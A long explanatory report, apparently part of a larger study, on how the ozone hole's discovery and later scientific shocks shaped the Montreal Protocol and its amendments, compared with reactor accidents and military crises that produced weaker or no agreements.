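Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin published the discovery of the ozone hole in *Nature* in May 1985, in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*. They pointed out that the usual models described the air at 30 degrees north and predicted only small changes for at least a decade, and that people often applied these results to the whole world. They saw no change in the circulation of the lower stratosphere, so they suggested that extreme cold had made Antarctic ozone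 unusually sensitive to chlorine. They were right about the cold and the chlorine but wrong about the chemical reactions. In 1986 Solomon, Garcia and colleagues proposed in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* that polar stratospheric clouds were responsible.

### Why the satellites had raised no alarm

American satellites had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since the 1970s, but their data had not revealed the ozone hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, gave the usual explanation in his testimony to the US Senate, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick, 2005): computers automatically rejected readings far below what the models predicted.

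According to RealClimate, a blog written by climate scientists, NASA's software flagged any ozone value under 180 units as unreliable but did not delete it. In 1984 the team processing the data for October 1983 noticed a large increase in flagged values and suspected a faulty sensor. They checked the data against the only current ground readings they could get, from the South Pole, which showed a normal 300 units. Those readings were wrong because the observers had read the wrong channels on their instrument. A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, also presented low readings from another Antarctic station in 1984, but few people paid attention.

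By December 1984 the NASA team trusted its data enough to submit a summary to a conference in August 1985. Even without the British paper, news of the ozone hole would probably have come out within months.

### A treaty before the cause was known

By then, governments had been discussing the ozone layer for years. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and in 1981 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) set up a group to draft a convention. This led to the Vienna Convention of March 1985. According to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, the convention covered research, monitoring and cooperation but did not limit any chemical.

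The negotiators in Vienna had tried to agree on limits. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted other governments to ban CFC spray cans, as several of them had already done. The European Community (EC), the forerunner of the European Union, preferred a cap on production capacity, and its companies had plenty of spare capacity. Each side proposed the measure that would cost it least. They settled for asking UNEP to continue the talks and to hold a conference on a protocol, in 1987 if possible.

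| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1985 | Governments sign the Vienna Convention |
| May 1985 | *Nature* publishes the Halley readings |
| November 1985 | *The New York Times* prints a NASA map of the hole |
| December 1986 | Formal talks on a protocol begin |
| 16 September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol |
| About two weeks later | Scientists announce the first results of an aircraft campaign over Antarctica |
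| 15 March 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel reports |

Delegates in Montreal knew that the hole existed but not what caused it. Some scientists thought that rising air with little ozone had pushed the ozone aside, and others blamed the solar cycle. The research campaign that settled the question was under way while the delegates were negotiating. One of its aircraft, a converted U-2 spy plane, flew into the hole and helped to show that chlorine was destroying the ozone.

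### A contest between chemical industries

The main dispute was between the United States and the EC, most of whose members were American allies. In November 1986 the State Department set out an American position calling for a freeze on the most damaging chemicals, followed by cuts aimed at eliminating them. *The Battle of Montreal* (Militello, 2019) describes a fight over the position within the Reagan administration. According to Benedick, opponents claimed that people could protect themselves with cowboy hats and sunglasses. The idea met with ridicule, and Reagan personally confirmed the American position.

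American companies had their own reasons to accept a treaty. They had already given up most CFC spray cans, and under a 1977 law the government could restrict other uses without proof of harm. If new limits were coming anyway, the companies would be better off under a treaty that also bound their foreign competitors. In September 1986 an alliance of about 500 producers and users accepted the idea of international controls.

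DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, also came out that year in favour of an international cap on the growth of emissions. Many people suspected that it hoped to sell the replacements. DuPont had a head start on its competitors, but it was gambling that its research would succeed. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) reports that DuPont had spent about $70 million on research into substitutes in the late 1970s but revived the programme only in 1986. In 1988 the industry still did not expect to make the main new refrigerant on a commercial scale before 1993. These figures suggest that The Option Space, a blog about AI policy, is wrong to say that DuPont already had profitable alternatives.

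The EC had become the largest producer of CFCs after the United States banned their use in spray cans, and it exported much of what it made. Britain's ICI and France's Atochem wanted to protect that business, and company executives often sat on official delegations. Benedick recalled seeing an EC negotiating instruction written on Atochem's letterhead.

Benedick lists the Soviet Union among the opponents of controls. Robert Reinstein, an American trade official at the talks, told ADST, an oral-history archive of American diplomats, that the Soviet delegates had been fairly quiet. Their main worry was halons, bromine compounds used to put out fires in aircraft cockpits. The American armed forces also needed halons, so the two superpowers wanted the same thing on this point.

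The rivalry behind the Montreal Protocol was therefore mainly commercial. Reinstein called the talks "a quasi-trade negotiation" between governments representing companies that were ahead in the search for substitutes and companies that were behind. A country that restricted CFCs before its competitors might lose sales and jobs, but it did not have to fear an attack. Governments could also tolerate some cheating, because a few years of extra emissions would do gradual damage, whereas a secret lead in nuclear weapons might be decisive.

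This makes Montreal a weaker precedent for military rivals than the test ban or the hotline. It is better evidence of how governments can overcome the fear that restraint will hand a market to competitors. The treaty's halon provisions, which most concerned the armed forces, were also its most lenient, requiring a freeze but no cuts. That may have been due as much to the lack of good substitutes as to military objections.

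### What governments agreed in Montreal

The treaty covered five CFCs and three halons and measured every limit against 1986. Its main terms were:

- **CFCs:** a freeze from mid-1989, a cut of 20 percent from mid-1993 and a cut of 50 percent from mid-1998.
- **Halons:** a freeze from 1992.
- **Trade:** a ban on importing these chemicals from countries outside the treaty. A ban on products that contained them, such as refrigerators, was to follow once the parties had agreed on a list. Within five years they would also decide whether to restrict goods made with CFCs, such as electronics.
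- **Developing countries:** a delay of ten years, provided they used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year.

The negotiators had been stuck for months on what to limit. The EC wanted to limit production, while the United States wanted to limit consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. Reinstein recalled that Europe exported about 40 percent of its output. If it made 100 units, it would export 40 and use 60. If the treaty then halved production without limiting consumption, Europe could stop exporting and use all 50 remaining units itself. Its own use would fall by only a sixth, while its customers abroad would get nothing.

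Reinstein and an EC official worked out a compromise over dinner. The treaty would limit both production and consumption, and companies could shift some production between countries so they could close whole plants instead of running them well below capacity. Neither man's instructions allowed him to propose this, so they asked a Swedish delegate to do it.

The trade rules were meant to remove the advantage of staying out of the protocol. Otherwise, a country that kept using CFCs could make cheaper refrigerators and take customers from manufacturers that had switched. Reinstein was thinking of South Korea, which was industrialising quickly and had sent nobody to Montreal. Countries that stayed out but could show they met the limits were exempt from the restrictions.

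Developing countries used little of these chemicals, and most took little part in the talks. An Indian diplomat told Benedick that ozone was a "rich man's problem – rich man's solution". The ten-year delay gave them more time to comply, but a fund to help them came only in 1990.

The Soviet Union also won a concession. The treaty let a country finish, within limits, CFC plants that were already in its national plan and under construction or contract. This clause was written with the Soviet five-year plan in mind. Governments also agreed to review the treaty's controls regularly from 1990, so they could settle for a 50 percent cut without agreeing that it was enough.

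### Did the hole produce the treaty?

Benedick says the ozone hole did not influence the talks. During them, he writes, most scientists regarded the hole as an anomaly that did not fit their models and might have a natural cause. The case for controls rested on predictions of a slow, worldwide loss. Thirty years of measurements had shown no clear loss over the middle latitudes, and the models predicted none for at least another twenty years at existing emission levels. Militello likewise writes that the British paper had a "negligible impact" on the talks.

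Other accounts disagree. Reinstein called the discovery "one of the big events affecting the negotiations", IISD says it spurred governments on, and The Option Space calls it a warning shot that created public and political urgency. The Option Space adds that the hole had this effect only because institutions and proposals were already in place.

Each of these witnesses has weaknesses. Benedick was urging senators in 2005 to act on climate change before the science was complete, and his argument was stronger if the ozone negotiators had acted without visible proof. Reinstein joined the talks only in April 1987 and was mainly concerned with trade. Militello also writes, incorrectly, that the British team proved Molina and Rowland's theory in 1985.

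The two views can be reconciled. Benedick told his delegation never to exaggerate the science, because opponents could use any mistake against them. Citing a hole that scientists could not yet explain was risky, so its absence from the formal case is weak evidence that it had no effect on voters, legislators or the delegates themselves. People who had seen the satellite maps could worry about the hole before scientists agreed on its cause.

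But governments had set 1987 as the target for a treaty before they heard of the hole. CFC production was also growing again by several percent a year, which the National Academies' *The Ozone Layer and Ultraviolet Radiation* gives as one of the main reasons for renewed interest in controls. The European producers knew about the hole and still resisted until the end. No account identifies a concession that a government made before September 1987 because of the hole. The hole probably made agreement somewhat faster and the cuts somewhat deeper, but some kind of protocol was likely anyway.

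### March 1988

The first results from the aircraft campaign, announced about two weeks after the signing, showed high levels of active chlorine and the largest seasonal ozone loss yet. On 15 March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists brought together by NASA, published its review of all the measurements. It linked the hole to CFCs and halons, and found that ozone had also declined between 1969 and 1986 over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan. The models used in the negotiations had not predicted these smaller losses or the hole.

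Chlorine over Antarctica had risen from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 with no visible effect on ozone before the ozone collapsed. By 1988 the level was about 3. Benedick explains that holding it there would have made the hole permanent, and the treaty would still have let it rise. A gas that lasts a century in the air loses about 1 percent of its total each year. If annual emissions equal 5 percent of that total, halving them still leaves it growing by 1.5 percent a year.

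On 4 March DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. On 24 March, nine days after the panel's report, the company announced that it would aim to stop making CFCs. Its managers later said the science was the reason. This is much stronger evidence that a shock changed DuPont's position than anything from the 1987 talks, because the company had refused the same step less than three weeks earlier.

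Falkner argues that DuPont's decision was not automatic. He considers the panel's evidence less conclusive than Benedick does, and most companies that used CFCs kept defending the 1987 limits as a reasonable compromise. DuPont could have done the same, but it expected tighter rules and hoped that moving first would let it influence how quickly they came. It was also well placed to sell the replacements, and it spent more than $30 million researching them that year.

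The announcement split the industry, made it harder for other producers to argue that a complete phase-out was impossible, and influenced the American government's position. In December 1988 Hoechst, the largest German producer, accepted an eventual phase-out after a parliamentary commission called for a 95 percent cut. This was a small sacrifice, since CFCs made up only about 0.5 percent of the company's sales. When the Montreal Protocol came into force on 1 January 1989, it required a 50 percent cut, which was less than these two companies had said they would accept.

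## 1989 to 1992: how London and Copenhagen strengthened the Montreal Protocol

In May 1989, four months after the Montreal Protocol took effect, its members held their first meeting, in Helsinki, and agreed that a 50 percent cut in CFCs was too small. They resolved to end their production and use by 2000. The resolution was not binding, but in London in June 1990 they made the date compulsory, and in Copenhagen in November 1992 they brought it forward to 1996. Governments never tightened the Limited Test Ban Treaty or the Early Notification Convention in this way. The ozone treaty grew in *depth*, the extent to which an agreement makes states act differently than they would have without it.

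### Adjustments and amendments

Governments had agreed to hold reviews at least every four years from 1990, and these drew on expert reports. In 1989 four panels reported on the science, the effects of ultraviolet radiation, the technology of substitutes and the economics. Many of the technology experts worked for companies that made or used the chemicals, so they knew which uses industry could give up.

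Governments can respond to the reports in two ways. An *adjustment* changes the size or timing of cuts in chemicals the treaty already lists. Under Article 2 of the Montreal Protocol, members receive a proposal at least six months before the meeting and must try to reach consensus, but they can adopt it by a two-thirds majority as a last resort. The adjustment binds every member six months after official notice, including any that opposed it, and does not need ratification. An *amendment* adds chemicals or rules and binds only the states that ratify it.

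Governments used both adjustments and an amendment in London. The adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, a little over eight months later, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment needed 20 ratifications and took more than two years to come into force. Even the European Community, which by then supported the new limits, did not approve it until December 1991. Ministers noted in the EEC Council's *Council Decision of 12 December 1991* (1991) that, of the two London texts, "only the amendment needs to be approved". The Copenhagen adjustments took ten months to come into force, and the Copenhagen Amendment took almost nineteen.

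The original voting rule also required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the members' total consumption, which favoured the United States and the European Community. The London Amendment replaced this condition with a requirement for separate majorities of developing countries and of the rest. Members have always managed to avoid a vote. In July 2026, when two countries wanted the same committee seat, the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, warned that a vote would be the first in the protocol's history.

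### What each round required

The dates below are for developed countries. They come from the 1987 terms, the Copenhagen decisions and, for London, the International Energy Agency's summary, *Montreal Protocol*. Developing countries had until 2010 to phase out most of these chemicals.

| Chemical and typical use | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs (refrigerators, foam) | 50% cut by 1998 | Phase-out by 2000 | Phase-out by 1996 |
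| Halons (firefighting) | Freeze from 1992 | Phase-out by 2000 | Phase-out by 1994 |
| Carbon tetrachloride (making other chemicals) | No limit | Phase-out by 2000 | Phase-out by 1996 |
| Methyl chloroform (cleaning metal) | No limit | Phase-out by 2005 | Phase-out by 1996 |
| HCFCs (replacing CFCs) | No limit | Reporting only | Freeze from 1996, phase-out by 2030 |
| Methyl bromide (fumigation) | No limit | No limit | Freeze from 1995 |

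HCFCs are chemically similar to CFCs but mostly break down before they reach the stratosphere. They still do some damage to the ozone layer, but companies had invested in them as the quickest replacement, and governments gave those companies decades to earn the money back.

Under the Protocol, a phase-out stops new production, apart from a few exempt uses, but people can keep using what has already been made. This made the early date for halons much easier for airlines and armed forces to accept. Aircraft still carry one of the halons because there is no good alternative, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

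To compare the rounds, scientists project the total amount of chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere under each set of rules. They count each bromine atom as about 60 chlorine atoms because bromine destroys ozone much faster. The chlorine projections in the next table come from NOAA, the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere. The skin cancer projections, for the United States and northwestern Europe, come from a 1996 paper in *Nature* by Harry Slaper and colleagues, who did not model the London rules separately.

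| Rules followed | Chlorine in the stratosphere | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | Nearly ten times the 1980 level by the mid-2050s | Four times as common by 2100 |
| Montreal, 1987 | Grows much more slowly | Twice as common by 2100 |
| London, 1990 | Still grows | Not estimated |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Falls | Peaks almost 10% higher, around 2060 |

The 1987 treaty therefore delayed the damage, and the projections showed a decline only after Copenhagen. The first row is the least certain because it assumes that CFC production would have kept growing for decades. Governments would probably have acted once the damage became obvious.

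### Bad news before each meeting

The experts' findings grew worse before both meetings. Delegates preparing for London learned from a report kept by the Ozone Secretariat that winter ozone over the northern middle latitudes had fallen by 3 to 5.5 percent between 1969 and 1988, and that no known natural process explained the loss. The Arctic stratosphere also showed signs of the chemistry behind the Antarctic hole. Two months before the London meeting, Prather and Watson (1990), in *Stratospheric ozone depletion and future levels of atmospheric chlorine and bromine*, calculated that chlorine would rise for another decade whatever governments did, and that it could return to its level before the Antarctic hole appeared only under stricter limits than those under discussion.

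These findings were less sudden than the discovery of the ozone hole. They came through a process set up to collect such findings, at a meeting already scheduled to act on them.

A shock did precede the Copenhagen meeting. On 3 February 1992 NASA announced that its aircraft had measured record levels of active chlorine over the Northern Hemisphere, and its scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over populated areas that spring. Three days later the US Senate voted 96 to 0 for a faster phase-out. On 11 February President George H. W. Bush announced that American production of CFCs would stop by the end of 1995, the deadline later adopted at Copenhagen, instead of by 2000 as the law then required.

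The warning very probably influenced Bush, who changed his policy eight days later. But the European Community had already passed a law in March 1991 to end CFC production by mid-1997, so the warning may have brought the worldwide phase-out forward by only a year or two.

No northern hole opened that spring, because the Arctic stratosphere had warmed in time. Critics accused NASA of scaremongering, but governments kept the new date. They could do so because giving up CFCs was by then proving much easier than they had expected.

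### The falling cost of doing without

In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that halving CFC use over ten years would cost $3.55 for each kilogram avoided. By 1993 it estimated that ending CFC use altogether by 1996, a much harder target, would cost $2.45 per kilogram, or 31 percent less.

Many CFC users found that they could do without a replacement chemical, which early estimates had assumed most would need. Electronics companies had used CFCs to wash circuit boards after soldering, and some changed the soldering so that the boards needed no washing. The Canadian company Northern Telecom spent about $1 million on the change and saved about $4 million. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, gives the technology panel much of the credit for this progress. Its members were engineers who took solutions back to their own firms, and at each review the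 parties could then agree to limits that would have looked reckless at the previous one.

The best-known global estimate of costs and benefits comes from Canadian work of the late 1990s and covers 1987 to 2060. It put the cost of the phase-out at $235 billion and the avoided damage to fisheries, crops and materials at $459 billion. The benefits exclude health, although the researchers also expected over 300,000 fewer skin cancer deaths. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025), from the environmental policy institute IGSD, still uses this estimate. For the 1987 cuts alone, the American government estimated costs to the United States of $21 billion and benefits of about $3.6 trillion. Most of those benefits were lives saved in the distant future, so the total depends heavily on how one values future lives today.

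### China, India and the Multilateral Fund

Neither China nor India signed in 1987. They used few CFCs, but together they had about two billion people, and China in particular was equipping millions of homes with refrigerators. If both had raised their use to the treaty's ceiling for developing countries, 0.3 kilograms per person, they would have consumed about 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half of what the world used in 1986.

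Developing countries argued that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay for the remedy. Most Western governments came to accept this, but the United States opposed a new fund until about two weeks before the London meeting. It worried less about the sum than about setting a precedent, because developing countries would want a similar fund for climate change. It dropped its opposition once the text said that the fund set no precedent for other environmental problems.

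The Multilateral Fund began with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, and donors promised $80 million more if China and India joined. *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, a history of the negotiations, gives the total of $240 million in its contents list. The fund pays the extra cost of complying, such as the cost of refitting a refrigerator factory to use a new coolant. Seven developing countries and seven others sit on its executive committee, and a decision needs a majority of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can spend the money alone.

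Technology was harder to agree on. India wanted a guarantee that developing countries would have to make their cuts only if they received the know-how. Western governments answered that private companies owned the patents and could not be ordered to sell. As a compromise, members promised to take "every practicable step" to transfer technology on fair terms and acknowledged that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on the money and the technology. A country that received too little of either could say so, and the other members could not start proceedings against it while they considered the complaint.

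China joined in June 1991 and India a year later. The promise on technology helped them less than the money did. According to Jayashree Watal, an Indian trade expert, a foreign supplier asked an Indian company to pay $25 million for the process to make the main new refrigerant. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC plants.

The fund still operates, although donors have become less generous. In July 2026 experts estimated that developing countries would need between $1.2 billion and $1.7 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *OEWG48* (2026). In November members settled on $695 million, which the Ozone Secretariat called adequate. Almost half of that was unspent money from earlier years.

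### Why the trade limits made joining pay

The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the protocol's trade limits changed what a government gained by staying out. Ordinarily a country does best to let others protect the ozone layer, because it gets the same protection and avoids the cost. But the protocol restricted members' trade with non-members. It banned imports of the listed chemicals from them, and the London Amendment extended the ban to exports and to the newly listed chemicals.

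Suppose, with invented numbers, that switching to substitutes costs a country 2 and that its trade in the affected goods is worth 10. If it joins the treaty, it pays the 2 and loses its trade with non-members. If it stays out, it loses its trade with members.

| Share of its trade that is with members | Loss if it joins | Loss if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 + 7 = 9 | 3 |
| 60% | 2 + 4 = 6 | 6 |
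| 90% | 2 + 1 = 3 | 9 |

The country is better off joining only if membership is above 60 percent. Each new member makes joining more attractive for the next, so the treaty can either attract almost every country or fail to get started. This is an assurance game, like a stag hunt with many players. If the Multilateral Fund also pays the switching cost of 2, the tipping point falls to 50 percent.

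In case ratification was slow, the drafters delayed the treaty's entry into force until at least eleven countries with two thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Governments that ratified early would therefore not have to cut trade with most of the world while the treaty had few members.

Barrett thought the threat to stop trading was credible, although such threats often aren't because they also hurt the country that makes them. Manufacturers inside the treaty had paid for substitutes and wanted protection from cheaper goods made outside it, so their governments had good reason to enforce the ban. But in 1993 the members decided that they could not practicably extend it to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics, because a customs officer cannot tell whether a factory used CFCs to clean a circuit board.

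It is hard to tell how many countries joined because of the trade limits, since the money arrived at about the same time. Taiwan is the most useful case because it received nothing from the fund. It could not join the treaty because it is not a member of the United Nations, but it followed the treaty's limits anyway to protect its exports. South Korea, the country the American negotiators had worried about in 1987, joined in 1992. The treaty now has 198 parties, made up of every UN member and a few others.

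### Russia misses the deadline

Members adopted a procedure for handling violations in London and finalized it in Copenhagen. It relies on an Implementation Committee of ten members, two from each region. Another member or the Secretariat can bring a case to the committee, and a government can also report itself. The committee looks for a way to bring the country back into compliance and recommends steps to the full meeting of members, which can offer help, issue a caution or suspend the country's rights under the treaty, including its trading rights.

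The first serious test came in May 1995, when Russia and several of its neighbours announced that they would miss the 1996 deadline. Russia had inherited the Soviet Union's CFC plants, and with its economy collapsing, it asked for several more years. It did not qualify for the Multilateral Fund, which serves only developing countries. Smugglers were already selling Russian CFCs in the West.

That December the other members refused to change the deadline. They offered to support international funding if Russia produced a detailed plan and better data, and they barred it from exporting the chemicals except to certain former Soviet republics. They recorded Russia's objection and adopted the decision without a vote. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, paid to convert Russian factories, and in 1998 the World Bank and a group of governments arranged to buy out the remaining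 production. Production ended in December 2000, almost five years late.

Rewarding a country for breaking its promise might encourage others to do the same. But the money was conditional, and the export ban reduced what Russia could earn by delaying, so the incentive was probably small. A harsher response might have driven Russia out of the treaty with its factories still running.

### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

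Russia had reported its own violation, but in May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues described one that nobody had admitted. Atmospheric CFC-11 was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. This implied that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, even though every country reported almost no production.

Investigators from an environmental group found Chinese foam manufacturers who said openly that they used CFC-11. In 2019 scientists used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace between 40 and 60 percent of the increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China denied that production was widespread but raided factories and improved its monitoring, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their earlier level. Nobody has fully explained the rest of the increase.

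The speed of the response mattered. Simulations in *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* suggested that ten years of such production would delay the end of the ozone hole by a few years, and much larger emissions by well over a decade.

To verify compliance, the protocol relies on countries' own figures for production and trade, with no international inspectors. As with the fallout from open-air nuclear tests, the atmosphere provides an independent check, but a slower one. CFC-11 from one factory looks the same as CFC-11 from another or from an old refrigerator. Only a nearby monitoring station can show where it came from, and most of the world doesn't have one. In November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat, members discussed adding stations in poorly covered regions but could not agree on how to run them.

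### The Kigali Amendment and the state of the ozone layer

In October 2016, members meeting in Rwanda adopted the Kigali Amendment to limit hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs in many uses. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Members could extend the treaty without a sudden alarm because they already had a fund, trade rules, expert panels and an industry with substitutes to sell. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) describes seven years of negotiations and credits the amendment with avoiding up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. Because this was an amendment, 23 of the 198 parties are still not bound by it ten years later.

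*Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's World Meteorological Organization (WMO), reports that ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third from their peak around 2000, relative to levels before the hole. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Those dates come from the 2022 assessment, and the next full assessment is due at the end of 2026.

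The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of recovery, because it depends heavily on the weather. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, after unusually strong polar winds kept the air cold. Scientists quoted by NOAA (2026) estimated that it would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger with the chlorine levels of 2000. They still expect the ozone layer to recover later this century.

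The treaty still has one large gap. It exempts feedstocks, the chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because its drafters assumed that only about 0.5 percent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that these emissions are delaying recovery. Scientific Frontline's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* (2026) puts the delay at about seven years. The 2022 assessment had estimated that eliminating the emissions would bring recovery forward by almost four years. Members discussed feedstocks in November 2025 but postponed a decision.

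## Shocks that brought no agreement, or a weak one

Governments kept tightening the Montreal Protocol for decades, but they agreed on much less after other shocks, some of them far deadlier. The five cases below are two reactor accidents, two periods of military tension and a pandemic, so each resembles Cuba, Chernobyl or the ozone hole in some way. They are not a fair sample of failures, because people tend to forget shocks that led to nothing.

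### Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from a reactor. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Very little radioactivity escaped and nobody died, but officials contradicted each other in public and about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and a cover-up, had opened in American cinemas twelve days before the accident.

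The main reforms were domestic. A presidential commission criticised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning. In December 1979 the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose engineers inspect member plants and compare their performance. Each company had a selfish reason to join, since another accident at any plant might turn the public against all of them.

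Foreign governments mostly wanted information. The State Department sent them the American regulator's reports, and France and the Netherlands sent observers. The IAEA revised its voluntary safety standards and in 1982 began sending teams of experts to nuclear plants when governments invited them. The agency's members adopted no binding rules on nuclear emergencies until after Chernobyl.

The simplest explanation for the lack of a treaty is that the accident harmed no other country and exposed faults that Americans could correct themselves. The near miss was also easy to find reassuring, because the thick building around the reactor contained almost all the radioactivity. Chernobyl's reactors had no such building. But the accident did lead to an institution that nuclear operators in other countries could copy after Chernobyl.

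### The war scare of 1983

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace on its way from Alaska to Seoul. All 269 people on board died. Moscow first said the plane had flown on, then that it had been spying. In November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in a command exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert, apparently in case the exercise was cover for a real attack.

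How close Able Archer came to causing a war is still disputed. American intelligence analysts concluded in a 1984 estimate that Soviet leaders had not expected an imminent attack. A presidential advisory board thought the danger had been real, in a 1990 report that stayed secret until 2015. The historian Simon Miles argued in 2020, from Warsaw Pact records, that the scare was largely a myth. Either way, hardly anyone in the West noticed any danger at the time, so Able Archer could not have created public pressure for an agreement as the Cuban crisis had.

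No arms control agreement followed. The Soviet delegation walked out of talks on medium-range missiles on 23 November 1983, when American missiles began to arrive in West Germany, and did not return to arms talks until March 1985. The destruction of the airliner did lead to some narrow measures. In May 1984 governments amended the main civil aviation treaty to forbid the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight, but the amendment came into force only in 1998. In 1985 the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan agreed to improve contact between their air traffic controllers in the North Pacific.

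President Reagan's policy did change. On 18 November 1983 he wrote in his diary that the Soviets seemed so afraid of an attack that somebody ought to tell them none was coming. In a televised speech on 16 January 1984 he called for dialogue. The political scientist Beth Fischer argued in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that the events of autumn 1983 had frightened him into changing his policy. Others point out that he had met the Soviet ambassador privately in February 1983, before any of these events, and that he faced an election in 1984. The diary is good evidence that the scare affected him, but weaker evidence that it changed American policy.

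Reagan also had no healthy Soviet leader to negotiate with. Yuri Andropov was dying, and his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, was ill for most of his thirteen months in office. The loss of the airliner drew each side's attention to its rival more than to a shared danger. Many Americans took it as proof of Soviet brutality, while Soviet leaders treated it as an American provocation.

### The EP-3 collision and the balloon

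On 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on the Chinese island of Hainan, where the authorities detained its crew of 24. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, needed almost half a day to find anyone at the Foreign Ministry who would talk to him, partly because it was a Sunday. Prueher recalled in The Wire China that the ministry was not accepting American calls.

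The presidents had had a direct line since 1998, but accounts conflict on whether George W. Bush used it. Michael Green, a former White House official, says in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* that Bush tried 12 times to reach President Jiang Zemin and failed. A Digital Journal article reports that Bush and his aides thought a hotline call premature, but it covers only the first evening, so Bush may have tried later. Either way, Prueher ended the crisis through what Elleman (2019), in *The EP-3 Standoff and Diplomatic Resolution (2001)*, describes as ten days of intensive negotiations. In the American letter that settled it, *Amb. Prueher to Foreign Minister Tang (EP-3 Incident), 2001*, Prueher told the pilot's family and the Chinese people that the Americans were "very sorry for their loss".

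The collision produced no new agreement at the time. The two defence ministries set up a telephone line in 2008. In 2014 they agreed on non-binding rules for encounters at sea, and in 2015 they added rules for encounters in the air.

The telephone line was tested on 4 February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States for several days. According to the South China Morning Post, the Pentagon said it immediately requested a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China declined. Fortune (2023) reported that the Biden administration was trying to build up its own contacts with President Xi Jinping and other political leaders for when the military lines went unanswered. In June, Austin shook hands in Singapore with Wei's successor, Li Shangfu, who was under US sanctions, but the two had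 no substantial exchange, according to a report kept at George Washington University. High-level military contacts resumed only after the two presidents met that November.

American officials wanted communication lines that would work in an emergency, while China wanted the United States to stop surveillance flights near the Chinese coast. From Beijing's point of view, a reliable line would help the flights continue by making them safer. The Americans may fly less often if they worry that an incident might get out of hand. The Soviet navy had no such reason to hold back in 1972, when it agreed with the US Navy on rules to prevent collisions at sea, because the two navies' ships followed each other and both were at risk.

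Chinese officers may also lack the authority to speak for their government before its leaders have decided on a position. That would explain the silence in the first hours of a crisis, but not the months without contact in 2023. By then Beijing was withholding military talks in protest. It had suspended several channels in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan.

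### Fukushima, 2011

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of them melted down. Officials gave the accident the highest rating on the international scale, the same as Chernobyl's. More than 150,000 people left their homes, but the wind carried most of the radioactive material out over the Pacific.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted after Chernobyl, already covered the Fukushima plant's location, its design and the independence of its regulator. In 2010, Japan assured the other parties that it was complying. Hibbs (2015), in *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards*, concludes that Japan had not been complying and notes that nobody had the power to make it do so.

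Right after the Fukushima accident, Russia and Switzerland proposed making the IAEA's safety standards and peer reviews compulsory. China, India and the United States rejected this as an intrusion on their sovereignty, and in September 2011 the IAEA's members endorsed a voluntary action plan instead. Switzerland tried again in December 2013 by proposing an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The parties met in Vienna on 9 February 2015 to consider the amendment but could not reach consensus, so they adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) contains the texts of the proposed amendment and the declaration.

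| | Swiss amendment | Vienna Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding on states that ratified it | Political commitment |
| New plants | Design to prevent accidents and avoid long-term contamination off site | Much the same aim |
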